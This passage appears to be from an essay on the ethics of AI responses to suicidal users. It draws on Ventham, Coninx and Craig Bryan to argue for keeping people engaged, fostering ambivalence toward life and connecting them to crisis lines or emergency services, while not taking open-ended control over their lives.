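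Inner conflict can also protect people. Ventham and Coninx cite the psychologist Craig Bryan, who stresses that a person can move quickly from uncertainty to certainty, at times that are hard to predict. Encouraging ambivalence in someone who feels determined to die, or giving it time to return, can save their life. An AI that followed the inner-coherence condition too literally would treat the returning conflict as a drawback.

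The wish to live and the wish to die also belong on separate scales. Bryan argues that suicidal behavior comes mainly from the lack of a strong wish to live. Ventham and Coninx also cite a 2005 study in which patients whose wish to live was at least as strong as their wish to die were less likely to die by suicide. A strong wish to live can protect someone whose wish to die is also strong, which is another reason for an AI to rate the two sides of a conflict separately.

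Leaving people to think the matter through alone can also be dangerous. Those who see themselves as a burden on others may be somewhat more likely to attempt suicide. Ventham and Coninx explain that such a person may sincerely ask what would be best for everyone and reach a terrible answer, because they start from the belief that they are a burden. Ventham and Coninx describe the aim of intervention as guiding the conflict toward life, so they don't want helpers to be neutral about how it ends.

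The widow can still choose the treatment later, but someone in immediate danger may never make another choice if no one intervenes. Concern for a person's future decisions therefore favors restraint with the widow and intervention with the person in danger. It would favor intervention even if that person felt no ambivalence, which fits Ventham and Coninx's view that the justification has to come from something other than ambivalence.

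An AI also has to act to gain time. If it suspended itself because the person's wishes were in conflict, it would leave that person alone at the worst moment. It should stay in the conversation, help the person reach a crisis line or someone they trust, and involve emergency services if the danger is immediate. These reasons support getting someone through a crisis and into human care, but not open-ended control over their life, because that would take away their ability to decide, which the intervention was meant to protect.
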